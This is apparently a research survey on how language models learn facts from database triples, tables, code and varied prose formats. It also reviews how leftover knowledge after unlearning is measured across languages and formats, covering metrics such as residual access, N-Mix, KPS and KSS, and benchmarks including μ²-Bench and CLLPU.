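| TriviaQA (matched) | 53.1% | 52.2% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Natural Questions (matched) | 43.7% | 40.3% | 44.4% | 44.2% |

"Matched" means that the test includes only questions for which Wikidata has a triple linking the answer to something named in the question.

The model learned at least as much from triples as from sentences. But it scored only 0.7 to 2.9 points higher than the original T5, which had probably seen many of these facts in prose already, so the scores are weak evidence about facts that occur only as triples.

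In a second, more informative experiment, Moiseev and colleagues trained a T5 with 800 million parameters on WikiMovies, a film database of 134,741 triples, which is small enough for a model of that size to memorise. The model went through the database about 380 times, compared with about 7 times for Wikidata.

| Triples needed | Example question | More web text | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | What films does Paresh Rawal appear in? | 23.5% | 71.5% |
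| Two | Who are the directors of the films written by Laura Kerr? | 32.8% | 33.6% |
| Three | Who directed the movies written by the writer of Millennium Actress? | 39.7% | 43.4% |

So the model could answer in prose about facts it had read as triples. But it was hardly any better at combining facts than T5 without the extra training, which scored 42.3% on the questions that need three facts.

Without the practice questions, the model might have gained much less from the triples, but Moiseev and colleagues didn't test that. The practice can't explain the 48-point gain by itself, because the comparison model had the same practice. Modern chatbots are in a similar position to their T5, because developers train them on huge numbers of questions and answers, though not usually on questions about the particular database.

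Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a current model. A current model is unlikely to lack space in its weights for the facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) found that a model with only 125 million parameters could memorise 1 million Wikidata facts with 95% accuracy when the facts were written as simple sentences.

### Turning triples into sentences

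The sentences in the T5 experiment came from KELM, a collection that Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020) describe in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*. They converted about 45 million Wikidata triples into about 18 million sentences, in three steps:

1. They looked for each triple's object in the opening section of the Wikipedia article on its subject, and took any sentence containing it as a statement of the triple. This worked for 35% of the triples.
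2. They trained T5 on these pairs to write a sentence from triples. At first it invented details. Given only the dates of birth and death of Neff Maiava, an American Samoan wrestler, it called him an Albanian actor. Further training on a small, clean dataset reduced such errors.
3. They grouped up to five triples about the same subject, had the model write text for each group, and threw out the worst 1% according to an automatic score.

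Human raters gave the text for a sample of 200 groups an average of 4.4 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and 4.6 for fluency. Agarwal and colleagues then added the sentences to the documents that a question-answering model searches, and its answers improved. This experiment tests what a model can look up, not what its weights contain.

A process like this can restore a fact that a developer has filtered out of the prose. If the triple (Mirela Tandove, place of birth, Aveiro) stays in the database, the process can generate "Mirela Tandove was born in Aveiro" again. The developer therefore has to filter the generated sentences too, or filter the triples before conversion.

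### Tables

Large models memorise tables. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six popular datasets that were online before 2021, including the Titanic passenger list and measurements of iris flowers. They gave the models a few rows of a file and asked for the next row word for word. In another test, they removed one distinctive value from a row, such as a name, and asked the models to fill it in.

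Both models could continue the opening rows of all six files. GPT-4 also reproduced rows from random places in four of them, so it had memorised more or less the whole table. Bordt and colleagues found no sign of memorisation for five datasets that were not freely available before 2022. Except for the iris data, open models had mostly memorised only the opening rows, which programmers often display in tutorials and notebooks.

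All of these prompts looked like the original file. Bordt and colleagues did not ask in an ordinary sentence how old a certain Titanic passenger was. Their results therefore show that the rows are in the weights, but not whether the model can use them to answer a question in prose.

Another experiment by Bordt and colleagues suggests that a model's memory of a table depends partly on the table's format. They asked models to predict one column from the others, for example whether a passenger survived. When they changed a few digits, renamed columns or reformatted the values, accuracy on the memorised datasets fell by an average of 6 points. The same changes made no difference on datasets the models had never seen. They also warn that a model may have memorised a table that no prompt can extract.

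Min, Hu and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing whether a model trained on tables can answer prose questions about them, in *Exploring the Impact of Table-to-Text Methods on Augmenting LLM-based Question Answering*. They collected 170 technical documents about telecommunications and computing products and prepared several versions, including one that kept the tables in Markdown, a plain-text format, and one in which ChatGPT rewrote them as prose. They trained models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on each version, then on question-answer pairs from a product support service. People then graded the models' answers to 500 further questions on a scale from 0 to 5.

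The models trained on prose scored only 0.11 to 0.16 points higher. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 3.05 with Markdown tables and 3.19 with prose. With GPT-4 as the grader, the gap was 0.24 to 0.83 points.

Tables made up only about 18% of the words, and the test questions also drew on the surrounding text. Min and colleagues did not train a model on the documents without the tables, so the small gap could mean either that models learn nearly as well from tables as from prose or that the tables contributed little to the answers in either version.

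Their explanation for the gap is that ChatGPT tended to repeat the product's name with each of its properties, so its version contained the relevant technical terms almost three times as often. A table may give the name only once, at the start of a row, and the property only once, at the top of a column. Repeating a name close to each fact may be what helps a model, and sentences are just one way to do that. When Min and colleagues let a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 look up the documents instead of recalling them, Markdown and ChatGPT's prose scored almost the same (3.72 and 3.71).

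Developers also make tables out of prose. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a small model rewrite web pages as tables, then trained new models on an equal mix of these and ordinary web pages. These models averaged 14.8 on 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for a model trained on DCLM, a well-regarded web collection. Each table came with a question and answer about its contents, so this isn't a test of facts that occur only in tables. But the result gives developers a reason to use such rewrites, and if a web page is turned into a table before a filter removes it, the table may remain.

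No controlled test appears to exist in which a model reads facts only as table rows and then answers prose questions about them.

### Code

There also seems to be no controlled experiment that showed a model facts only in JSON records, code comments or literals (values written directly into a program, such as "Aveiro" in Tandove's dictionary) and then asked for them in prose. Researchers could run one with TOFU's invented authors by describing half of them in JSON records and half in sentences, then asking about both in the same words.

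The nearest evidence comes from *Connecting the Dots*, in which Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied facts that the training data imply but never state. In one task, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on many short Python programs, each of which imports a function with a meaningless name and prints its output for one number, such as 6 for an input of 19. They then asked the model in words what the function computes. It could define most of the simple functions, such as dividing by 3 and rounding down, but had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

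Another task used facts closer to literal values in code. Its programs imported several hidden constants, each 0 or 1, and printed whether the sum of some of them was odd. When asked directly for the value of one constant, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The model can therefore learn something from code and put it into words. These tasks are harder than recalling a literal in that the model has to work out the fact for itself, but they are easier in other ways. Each function came with about 5,000 relevant examples, while a person's birthplace might occur in a single line of one file. The questions about functions and constants also usually began with the same line of Python as the training programs, which may have helped the model connect the two.

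In a third task, Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on ordinary sentences giving the distances between a place called "City 50337" and cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document named the place, but the model identified it 56% of the time on average across five such cities, after about 5,000 examples for each. A filter that deletes every statement of a fact can therefore leave enough scattered evidence for a model to reconstruct it, whether that evidence is in prose, a table of distances or a program. Treutlein and colleagues considered the ability too unreliable in the models of 2024 to matter for dangerous knowledge. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, so later models may well be more reliable.

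### Training format and test format

There is little direct evidence on tables and code, so the best guide to what makes recall work is experiments that vary the format within English prose. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) reports more than 4,000 of them on Google's Gemini 1.5 models.

Researchers first fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on 40 passes through 259 Wikipedia articles about sports and weather in 2024, which were too recent for it to have seen in earlier training. It then answered only 11% of simple questions about the articles correctly. One question asked for the heat index that a town in the Philippines had recorded on a particular day in April.

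To find out why, Zhao and colleagues taught the models sets of 20 to 4,000 facts in different formats, including question-answer pairs, Wikipedia-style articles, role-play conversations and reasoning problems. Each fact got about 10,000 characters of training text, whatever the format. The tests included direct questions, sentences to complete, articles with a blank to fill in and reasoning problems. They kept only test items that the model could always answer when given the information.

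Models usually did best when the test looked like the training data. But the effect was lopsided:

- After training on question-answer pairs, models did well on direct questions and also filled in blanks in articles. They even did this better than models trained on articles.
- After training on articles, models did relatively poorly on every test, and worst on direct questions.

Zhao and colleagues don't have a full explanation. Models are known to struggle to retrieve a detail from the middle of a long document when nothing before the question leads up to it, but that wouldn't explain why articles are worse even when the task is to fill in blanks in articles.

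Numbers were also harder to learn than categories, particularly from articles. The wrong answers usually had the right order of magnitude. For example, one model gave 912 as the number of donors to a campaign instead of 578. Accuracy fell as the number of facts rose, even though the amount of training text rose too. A large table full of figures has both problems, so after reading the same row, a model may be much less likely to give Tandove's birth year than her birthplace.

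The results also bear on TOFU, whose facts enter the model as question-answer pairs. If facts spread most easily from that format to others, TOFU may exaggerate how easily a model can restate facts it learned from documents. However, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on small datasets, and they caution that long training on large ones may behave differently. They didn't test tables, triples or code.

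### Practice with a kind of request

A model that fails on a new form may have learned the fact poorly, or it may have learned it well but be unable to respond to the request. Ordinary fine-tuning confounds these two causes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated them by training small models in two stages.

In the first stage, one model was trained on 1,000 invented facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." Another was trained on the same facts written as statements and in four other forms: a field with a value ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a line of dialogue and an instruction. In the second stage, both models were trained on 1,000 new facts written only as statements. Any difference in how well they recalled the new facts had to come from the first stage.

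| Start of the request | Model that practised on statements only | Model that practised on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Neither model had trained on any of the last four forms exactly as written, and both reproduced the new facts almost perfectly when the request looked like the training sentences. Quadrupling the length of the second stage left the first model at 0% on the second form. The model needed training on that kind of request rather than more exposure to the facts, and the training requests could be about other facts.

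Practice helped even when its answers were wrong. Averaged over the second and third forms in the table, accuracy on the new facts was 1.2% after practice on statements alone and 98.5% after practice with correct capitals of other countries. It was still 68.1% when Jang and colleagues gave every country in the practice data another country's capital, and 94.4% when the practice used currencies instead of capitals.

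They traced the effect to the model's internal state just before the answer, using the same kind of patching used to study languages. Copying this state from a request that worked into one that failed raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A state from a request about a different country worked almost as well (95.1%), as did one from a request about a currency (94.6%). The failing request therefore lacked mostly a general signal to produce an answer, which contained little about the particular fact. Copying the state from a failing request into a working one cut accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

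This signal also matters during learning. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues shifted the state towards that of another request form while the model read the new facts. They left the sentences unchanged and did not shift the state during the test. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" rose from 2.4% to 94.3%.

In earlier work with similar results, Heinzerling and Inui trained a model on Wikidata facts written as template sentences, then asked for the facts in other words. The model could handle very similar wordings immediately but needed 5 to 100 practice examples for less similar ones. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised 100 facts for each relation by rote, then practised new prompts on a sample of those facts. When tested on all the memorised facts with prompts they had never seen, they did better than models trained in a single stage. The practice questions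 in the T5 experiment may similarly have helped the model use facts from the film database.

"Capital of X: Y" resembles a line from a database, so these results are relevant to structured data. But Jang and colleagues only tested whether models that learned new facts from sentences could complete something like a database field. For Tandove, the model would have to do the reverse, learning from the field and answering with a sentence. Most of their experiments used a model with just 410 million parameters. The somewhat larger Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 60.3% of the requests in the second form without any intervention.

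A modern chatbot's training data describes millions of people in both records and prose, so the chatbot has probably had much of the practice that the small models lacked. If that practice also lets a model use facts from records in sentences, the chatbot could answer a question about Tandove after seeing only her table row in training.

### Separate encodings of one fact

Jang and colleagues' results suggest that a model stores a fact once but fails to retrieve it for some requests. Other evidence suggests that a model may store the same fact partly in separate copies, one for each kind of task.

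Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of OLMo-3-7B, a newer model in the OLMo family. They tested each fact in six ways, including completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from several options and judging whether a statement is true. If all of these draw on one record, then a model that can give a fact in one task should also be able to give it in any other task it has mastered. In symbols,

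$$E(f,t)\le\max\big(E(f,\text{any other task}),\,E(t)\big),$$

where *E*(*f*, *t*) is the first version of the model that reliably gives fact *f* in task *t*, and *E*(*t*) is the first version that can do task *t* for at least a quarter of the facts. Suppose the model can complete "The capital of France is" from version 20 and can handle multiple-choice questions from version 35. It should then pick Paris from a list by version 35 at the latest.

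The fact appeared late or never in 47.9% of the 1,031 cases that could test this prediction. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 50.3%. The direction mattered, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. When a model could already produce a fact itself, for example by answering an open question, the fact appeared on time in most other tasks in 40% to 90% of cases. When it could only pick the fact from a list or judge a statement about it, this happened in 3% to 42% of cases. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also reports that models begin to recall facts and to recognise them at different points in training, in the same order across model families.

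Elhelo and colleagues then searched the weights of four finished models for small groups of components that a model needs for one fact in one task. In OLMo-2-7B, switching off the group for a fact about a country's official language lowered accuracy on that fact in that task by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, fell by no more than 8%.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't store each fact in one place and retrieve it the same way every time. It's weaker evidence for completely separate copies. The search favored groups that affected one task and not the others, so it would tend to find whatever separation existed and miss what the tasks share. A group might also hold a link from the question to a shared record, though that link would have to be specific to the fact, since switching it off hardly affected other facts in the same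 task. Both accounts could be true, since a model could have some shared storage, some separate storage and different routes to each.

Reasoning helps a model compensate for disabled components. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the components for one task in Google's Gemma-2-9B, its accuracy at naming a landmark's country fell by 20% to 72% if it had to answer at once, but only by 12% to 30% if it could reason in writing first. Damage to the components for *other* tasks also reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned, which suggests that it was using them. A chatbot that fails to name Tandove's birthplace straight away might therefore find it after writing out other facts about her.

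All six tasks used ordinary English. If different questions about a fact in the same language can rely on partly different weights, questions that present the fact as a table row or a line of code could well do the same, but nobody seems to have checked. The finding is also a reason to expect that a fact unlearned in only one format may survive in others.

### Repeated and varied examples

Whether a model sees a fact in the same words or in varied ones affects what it can do with that fact. Many websites copy the same database record word for word, while people write about a famous person in many ways. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught invented facts to Qwen3 models in two ways. One repeated a single statement in two fixed formats. The other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers,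 and consequences of the fact.

One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. The researchers asked models to state such facts and to use them, for instance to say whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen. They gave every answer a strict grade, which required the right conclusion, and a lenient grade, which also accepted an answer that only contained the fact. Models trained on repeated statements scored 26 to 28 points higher on the lenient grade than on the strict one, because they often recited the fact without drawing the conclusion. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Eight times as much training on the repeated statement did not consistently improve scores on questions that required using the fact.

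O'Neill and colleagues then taught a model 20 facts in a row and tested it on the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly if it had learned every fact from repeated statements, and 46% if it had learned them from varied examples. A further experiment showed that the difference came from how the model learned the later facts. After 10 later facts, it still answered 44% to 48% of the questions about an earlier fact correctly if the later ones came in varied examples, and 8% to 9% if they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the earlier fact had no clear effect. Varied examples may help partly because they change the weights less, which the researchers did not control for.

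Many of the forgotten facts had left traces. In 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about an earlier fact. Yet in the median case, the log-probability it gave to a sentence stating the fact was still up by 69% of the increase that the original training had produced. Over two-thirds of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from facts taught later, so newer facts may have been interfering with older ones.

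O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that a higher probability for one sentence doesn't prove that anyone could recover the fact. The long series of updates also damaged the model more generally. After it was taught 20 facts with varied examples, its score on unrelated questions had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%.

### What a wrong answer in prose means

A model trained on Tandove's table row may still answer incorrectly when asked where she was born. It may not have learned the birthplace, or it may have learned the row only as a string to continue. It may also lack practice with that kind of question, or need to write out some reasoning first. Asking the question directly doesn't distinguish these causes, because they all produce the same wrong answer.

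A developer therefore can't conclude, from a model's failure to answer a question in prose, that it doesn't contain a fact it was trained on as a table, a triple or a program. Someone might still recover the fact by pasting in the neighbouring rows of the table, or by fine-tuning the model on records and questions about different people. The model might then answer "Aveiro" even though that answer wasn't in the prompt or the fine-tuning data.

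## How is leftover knowledge measured across languages and formats?

The simplest check on unlearning is to ask the model about the removed facts again and count the correct answers. This count can mislead across languages. If a model can't give Tandove's birthplace in Hindi, unlearning may have removed the fact, or the model may never have been able to recall it in Hindi. The model may also answer a Hindi question correctly but in Chinese, and a program that looks for Hindi words will mark that answer wrong.

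### Residual access

To separate what unlearning removed from what the model never knew, Skow and colleagues compare three models in each language. They calculate residual access as

$$R=\frac{p_{\mathrm{U}}-p_{\mathrm{O}}}{p_{\mathrm{FT}}-p_{\mathrm{O}}}.$$

Here *p* is the average likelihood of the correct answer, adjusted for its length. The subscripts stand for the unlearned model (U), the retain-only reference model (O, for "oracle") and the fine-tuned model before unlearning (FT). *R* is 100% if unlearning changed nothing and 0% if the unlearned model matches the reference.

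Suppose a developer unlearns a fact in English and gets these likelihoods:

| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After unlearning | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Retain-only reference | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Residual access | 0.15/0.75 = 20% | 0.20/0.25 = 80% |

The likelihoods after unlearning look alike, but unlearning removed four-fifths of what the model had learned in English and only one-fifth in Hindi.

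*R* measures the share of access that remains, not how likely a user is to get the answer. In this example, the answer is almost as unlikely in Hindi as in English, partly because the model was never good at giving it in Hindi. *R* is also unreliable when the likelihood was low to begin with. If the Hindi likelihood had started at 0.07, a fall to 0.06 would give an *R* of 50%, but such a small change could be noise.

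*R* is negative when the unlearned model assigns the correct answer a lower probability than a model that never trained on it. In a test of 174 language–script pairs, *R* after unlearning with gradient difference averaged about −10% across languages other than the one used for unlearning, but in the worst language the model kept 26% of its access to the removed facts. Negative values in some languages can cancel out leaks in others, so results should include the worst language as well as the average.

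The formula needs a reference model. Skow and colleagues could train one for each of their 103 fine-tuned models because the facts came from small datasets. For facts learned from the web, a developer would have to repeat the original training without those facts. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) leaves out measures that need an exactly unlearned model because they are currently impractical.

### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

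Suppose method A removes 60% of the model's access to the facts in English and 30% in Hindi, while method B removes 98% in English and 45% in Hindi. Method B seems to work better in Hindi, but it ran for longer, and method A might have overtaken it if A had continued. A method can also look effective because the model now produces only gibberish, or look harmless because it has barely changed the model.

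Skow and colleagues therefore compare methods after the same amount of forgetting in the languages used for unlearning. They test the model frequently and choose the first version that has lost at least 95% of its access on average across those languages, and at least 90% in each. In the worked example, English has lost only 80%, so they would continue unlearning until the English likelihood fell to about 0.09 before measuring Hindi.

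### Answers in the wrong language

Many tests compare the model's answer with the expected one word by word. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, show how badly this can go wrong. They taught Qwen2-7B facts about 40 invented people in five languages, then unlearned some of the facts in English only. They scored the answers by exact match, and also had ChatGPT judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, whatever its language. After gradient difference, the shares of correct answers were:

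| Language of the question | Removed facts, exact match | Removed facts, by meaning | Retained facts, exact match | Retained facts, by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
| German | 0% | 43% | 0% | 90% |
| Russian | 0% | 36% | 0% | 92% |
| Korean | 0% | 64% | 1% | 94% |
| Chinese | 64% | 64% | 86% | 94% |

The model answered almost every question in Chinese, which researchers call *language confusion*. As a result, when measured by exact match, it seemed to have lost everything outside Chinese, including the facts it was supposed to keep.

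To detect it, Hwang and colleagues devised the *N-Mix score*. A program splits an answer into all its overlapping n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive pieces of text) and identifies the language of each:

$$\text{N-Mix}_n=100\times\frac{\text{n-grams not in the language of the question}}{\text{all n-grams in the answer}}.$$

The final score is the average for fragment lengths *n* = 3, 4, 5 and 6, because language detection is unreliable on shorter fragments. An answer entirely in the language of the question scores 0, and one entirely in another language scores 100. Qwen2 scored 100 on English, German and Russian questions, 95.7 on Korean ones and 0 on Chinese ones. Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English, scored below 1 in every language.

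Hwang and colleagues suggest that gradient ascent makes the English words of an answer less likely, and a model with close links between languages can then switch to the equivalent words in another language. In support, they found that Llama 3.1, which is more multilingual than Llama 2, answered English questions in Spanish after the same treatment. This switching almost disappeared when they unlearned the facts in all five languages. But their explanation doesn't clearly explain why Qwen2 also switched to Chinese for German, Russian and Korean questions.

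The exact percentages are weak evidence of how much knowledge the model retained. Every score for the removed facts is close to a multiple of 1/14, which suggests the test had only 14 such questions per language. Some were easy to guess, since the profiles used only two genders, three religious affiliations and three levels of education. Random guessing would get about 20% right, and the study did not subtract the score of a reference model. The main finding doesn't depend on these details, because exact match also gave 0% for facts the model had clearly retained.

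N-Mix shows when a word-by-word score is untrustworthy, but not whether the answer is correct. It may also miss a single foreign word that reveals the fact. In a later example from the same research group, a model was supposed to answer in English with "wolves" but, after unlearning, preferred the Spanish "lobos" in an otherwise English sentence. Most fragments of that sentence would still look English.

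Word matching can fail within one language too. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning", in which standard scores fall almost to zero even though the model has only reworded the sensitive answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that the ranking of methods on RWKU, a test about real people, changed when a language model was used to judge answers instead of a word-overlap score.

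### Judging one fact across all languages

Even accurate scores for each language can hide what happened to individual facts. Suppose a developer tries to remove four facts about Tandove from two models:

| Fact | Model A, English | Model A, Spanish | Model B, English | Model B, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Birth year | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
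| Genre | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Mother's job | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Models A and B are each tested on four facts in two languages, and both score 50% in each language. Model A no longer gives two of the facts in either language, but model B gives a different two in each, so someone who asks in both languages gets all four.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Beyond Language*, propose two scores that follow each fact across languages. The *Knowledge Persistence Score* (KPS) starts with the target facts that the model fails to give in one language and measures how often it still gives them in others:

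$$\mathrm{KPS}(\ell_1)=\text{average over }\ell_2\text{ of }\frac{\text{target facts wrong in }\ell_1\text{ but right in }\ell_2}{\text{target facts wrong in }\ell_1}.$$

In the example, it is 0% for model A and 100% for model B.

The test used Llama 3.1 8B and 3,800 facts about 200 invented people. The model learned and unlearned these facts in eight languages, with Spanish and Afrikaans held out. After gradient ascent on 5% of the facts, the average KPS among the eight languages was 88%, so when a fact seemed to be gone in German, for example, the model usually still gave it in the other languages. With NPO, the average was 31%.

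A high KPS can also mean that unlearning did very little. The model may then get a few answers wrong by chance and get them right in another language. That seems likely for this gradient ascent result, because the second score shows that the model treated the target facts almost the same as the others.

That second score, the *Knowledge Separability Score* (KSS), checks whether the model has forgotten the target facts more than the facts it should keep. Each fact *i* first gets a forgetting score,

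$$S_i=1-\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell\in L}s_{i,\ell},$$

where *L* is the set of languages and *s* is either 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the likelihood of the correct answer. In the example, model A's four facts score 0, 0, 1 and 1, and model B's all score 0.5.

These scores can be turned into a KSS in two ways. *KSS-ROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen target fact has a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen retained fact, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. *KSS-PR* measures how rarely facts the model should have kept appear among those with the highest forgetting scores. It is the area under the curve of precision (the share of apparently forgotten facts that are real targets) against recall (the share of all targets that appear forgotten).

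The difference matters because retained facts far outnumber targets. The smallest test had 38 target facts and 3,762 retained ones. If all the targets and 5% of the retained facts looked forgotten, only 38 of those 226 facts would be targets. Pruning, which removes parts of the network that respond strongly to the target facts, had this problem. In the languages used for unlearning, its KSS-ROC was 0.91, the same as for gradient difference, but its KSS-PR was 0.12, compared with 0.46 for gradient difference. Pruning also damaged facts the model should have kept.

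KSS and KPS are averages, so they can hide a leak in one language. If a model has lost a target fact in seven languages but still gives it in Hebrew, the forgetting score is 0.875. That looks like near-complete removal, but a user can still get the fact by asking in Hebrew.

Hwang and colleagues kept people's names in their English spelling in these datasets, so the scores may overstate what someone could retrieve with a Russian or Hebrew spelling.

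### Two benchmarks from 2026

*FAME* (2025), a test about fictional actors, criticised earlier unlearning benchmarks for using only English data. Two newer benchmarks cover more languages but define success differently. *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether facts are also removed in languages in which the model never trained on them. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents CLLPU, which tests whether forgetting spreads exactly as far as the developer wants.

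| | μ²-Bench | CLLPU |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 12, of which each experiment uses four for training and four others as held-out languages | 10, all used to teach the facts |
| Data | 5,000 facts about 250 invented people, as 60,000 question-answer pairs | 800 pairs of facts from recent Wikipedia topics, as 72,000 question-answer pairs |
| Unlearning | In all four training languages | In one language at a time |
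| What counts as failure | The model still gives target facts in training or held-out languages, or loses other facts along with them | For global removal, the facts remain in other languages. For removal in one language, they disappear in others. Damage to related facts counts in both cases |

μ²-Bench has one setup with training languages in the Latin alphabet and another with languages in other scripts. In the second, Qwen2.5-7B learned facts in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai. After NPO on 1% of the people, its correct answers about them in the held-out languages fell from 26.9% to 5.0%. By that measure, unlearning worked well. But KSS-PR remained about 98% below the reference model's value, almost exactly where it had been before unlearning.

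This doesn't mean that the target facts survived. Before unlearning, the model could give only about a quarter of them in the held-out languages. It probably did no better on the retained facts, so most of the retained facts looked forgotten too. Unlike the unlearned model, the reference model had also trained on the retained facts in the held-out languages. Even perfect removal might therefore have left the unlearned model far below the reference.

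Hwang and colleagues also compare methods at roughly equal retention instead of equal forgetting. They adjust each method so that the likelihood of correct answers about retained facts stays at about 90% of its original value. This shows how much a method can remove for a given loss of retained knowledge, but not always how far the forgetting spreads. For example, after gradient ascent on 3% of the people, Google's Gemma 3 12B still answered every question about them correctly in the languages used for unlearning. Its almost unchanged score in held-out languages therefore doesn't show whether forgetting would have spread there.

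CLLPU uses real events that happened after the release of Llama 3.1, the model it tests. It pairs each fact to be removed with a similar fact to be kept, such as the damage caused by Hurricane Helene and by Hurricane Milton. The table below gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match, for the task of removing facts in every language:

| | Facts to remove, language of unlearning | Facts to remove, other languages | Related facts, language of unlearning | Related facts, other languages |
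|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Retain-only reference | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| SimNPO | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that removal was incomplete, because scores are higher in other languages than in the language of unlearning. But compared with the reference model, all these methods removed too much on average. In other languages, the residual-access formula, applied to word overlap instead of likelihood, gives −17% for NPO and −8% for SimNPO. Damage to related facts is the greater problem, as their scores in other languages fell by almost half or more.

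Average scores obscure knowledge that remains in particular languages. Unlearning with gradient difference in Bengali left a score of 0.52 for the target facts in English, while unlearning with the same method in English left only 0.01 in Bengali.

In CLLPU's other task, the model should forget a fact in one language and keep it in the rest. Shao and colleagues describe this as a stress test and don't claim it represents real removal of knowledge. Every method failed. The highest score for the target facts in the other languages was 0.18, down from 0.81 before unlearning. Forgetting that spreads strongly between languages counts as success in one task and failure in the other.

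In their results, the choice of measure also affects how much knowledge appears to be left. Comparing answers by the similarity of their vectors can make a wrong answer look like leftover knowledge, since the answers to two paired but different facts already have a similarity of about 0.5. Requiring an answer in a different language from the question can understate how much knowledge is left. This requirement lowered the score for target facts from 0.066 to 0.024, but the score for retained facts also fell, so some of the drop came from the difficulty of answering in another language.

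### Tests that teach the answer

Some tests try harder to recover a fact, for example by briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model on other data, or by adding to the prompt a string of tokens that an algorithm has optimised to draw out the missing answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that such tests can add knowledge to the model as well as reveal it.

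Fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors also raised its accuracy on questions about the others. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed and had not been trained on anything about those other authors, so it must have picked up patterns in the dataset or the question format. If an unlearned model improves after similar fine-tuning, some of the improvement may have the same cause.

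Their case against optimised prompts is weaker. They calculate that a string of 100 tokens can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to specify the answers that one such prompt had drawn out of an unlearned model on WMDP's biology questions. But the algorithm had optimised that prompt on fewer than ten questions, so it is unclear how the prompt could contain the answers to over a thousand others. They also trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions and used the copy to optimise a string, which raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have carried information from the trained copy or helped the original model use what it already knew.

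Results also change with the format of the answer. With an optimised prompt, accuracy on the biology questions was 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, and 26.3% when they checked the answer the model wrote. Guessing explains part of this gap, since a random choice of letter is right a quarter of the time. In another test, researchers looked for short added strings that make a model produce the right answer. NPO made this slightly harder when the model chose among the four letters, but easier when it wrote the answer out.

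None of this shows that unlearning works. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered accuracy on the biology questions to 29.9%, and fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%. Five examples on other topics are unlikely to have taught the model so many answers. A sensible control would be to give the same fine-tuning or prompt to the retain-only reference model and count only the extra recovery in the unlearned model as leftover knowledge.

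### What a test across data formats would need

Feng and colleagues recommend reporting a "cross-format leakage matrix", which shows how much a model reveals in each format. Their own formats are different ways of answering multiple-choice questions, but the same idea could apply to prose, tables, triples and code. If a developer unlearns a fact in form *i* and tests it in form *j*, the residual access is

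$$R_{i\to j}=\frac{p_{\mathrm{U}(i)}(j)-p_{\mathrm{O}}(j)}{p_{\mathrm{FT}}(j)-p_{\mathrm{O}}(j)}.$$

Four forms would require four unlearning runs, compared at equal forgetting, and would give 16 values.

Researchers would have to control the form in which the model learned each fact, so that they could tell whether the fact survived because unlearning changed too little or because the model had stored another copy. They would also have to train the model on each kind of request. Otherwise it might fail on table rows even before unlearning, and its score before unlearning, which is the denominator, would be close to zero.

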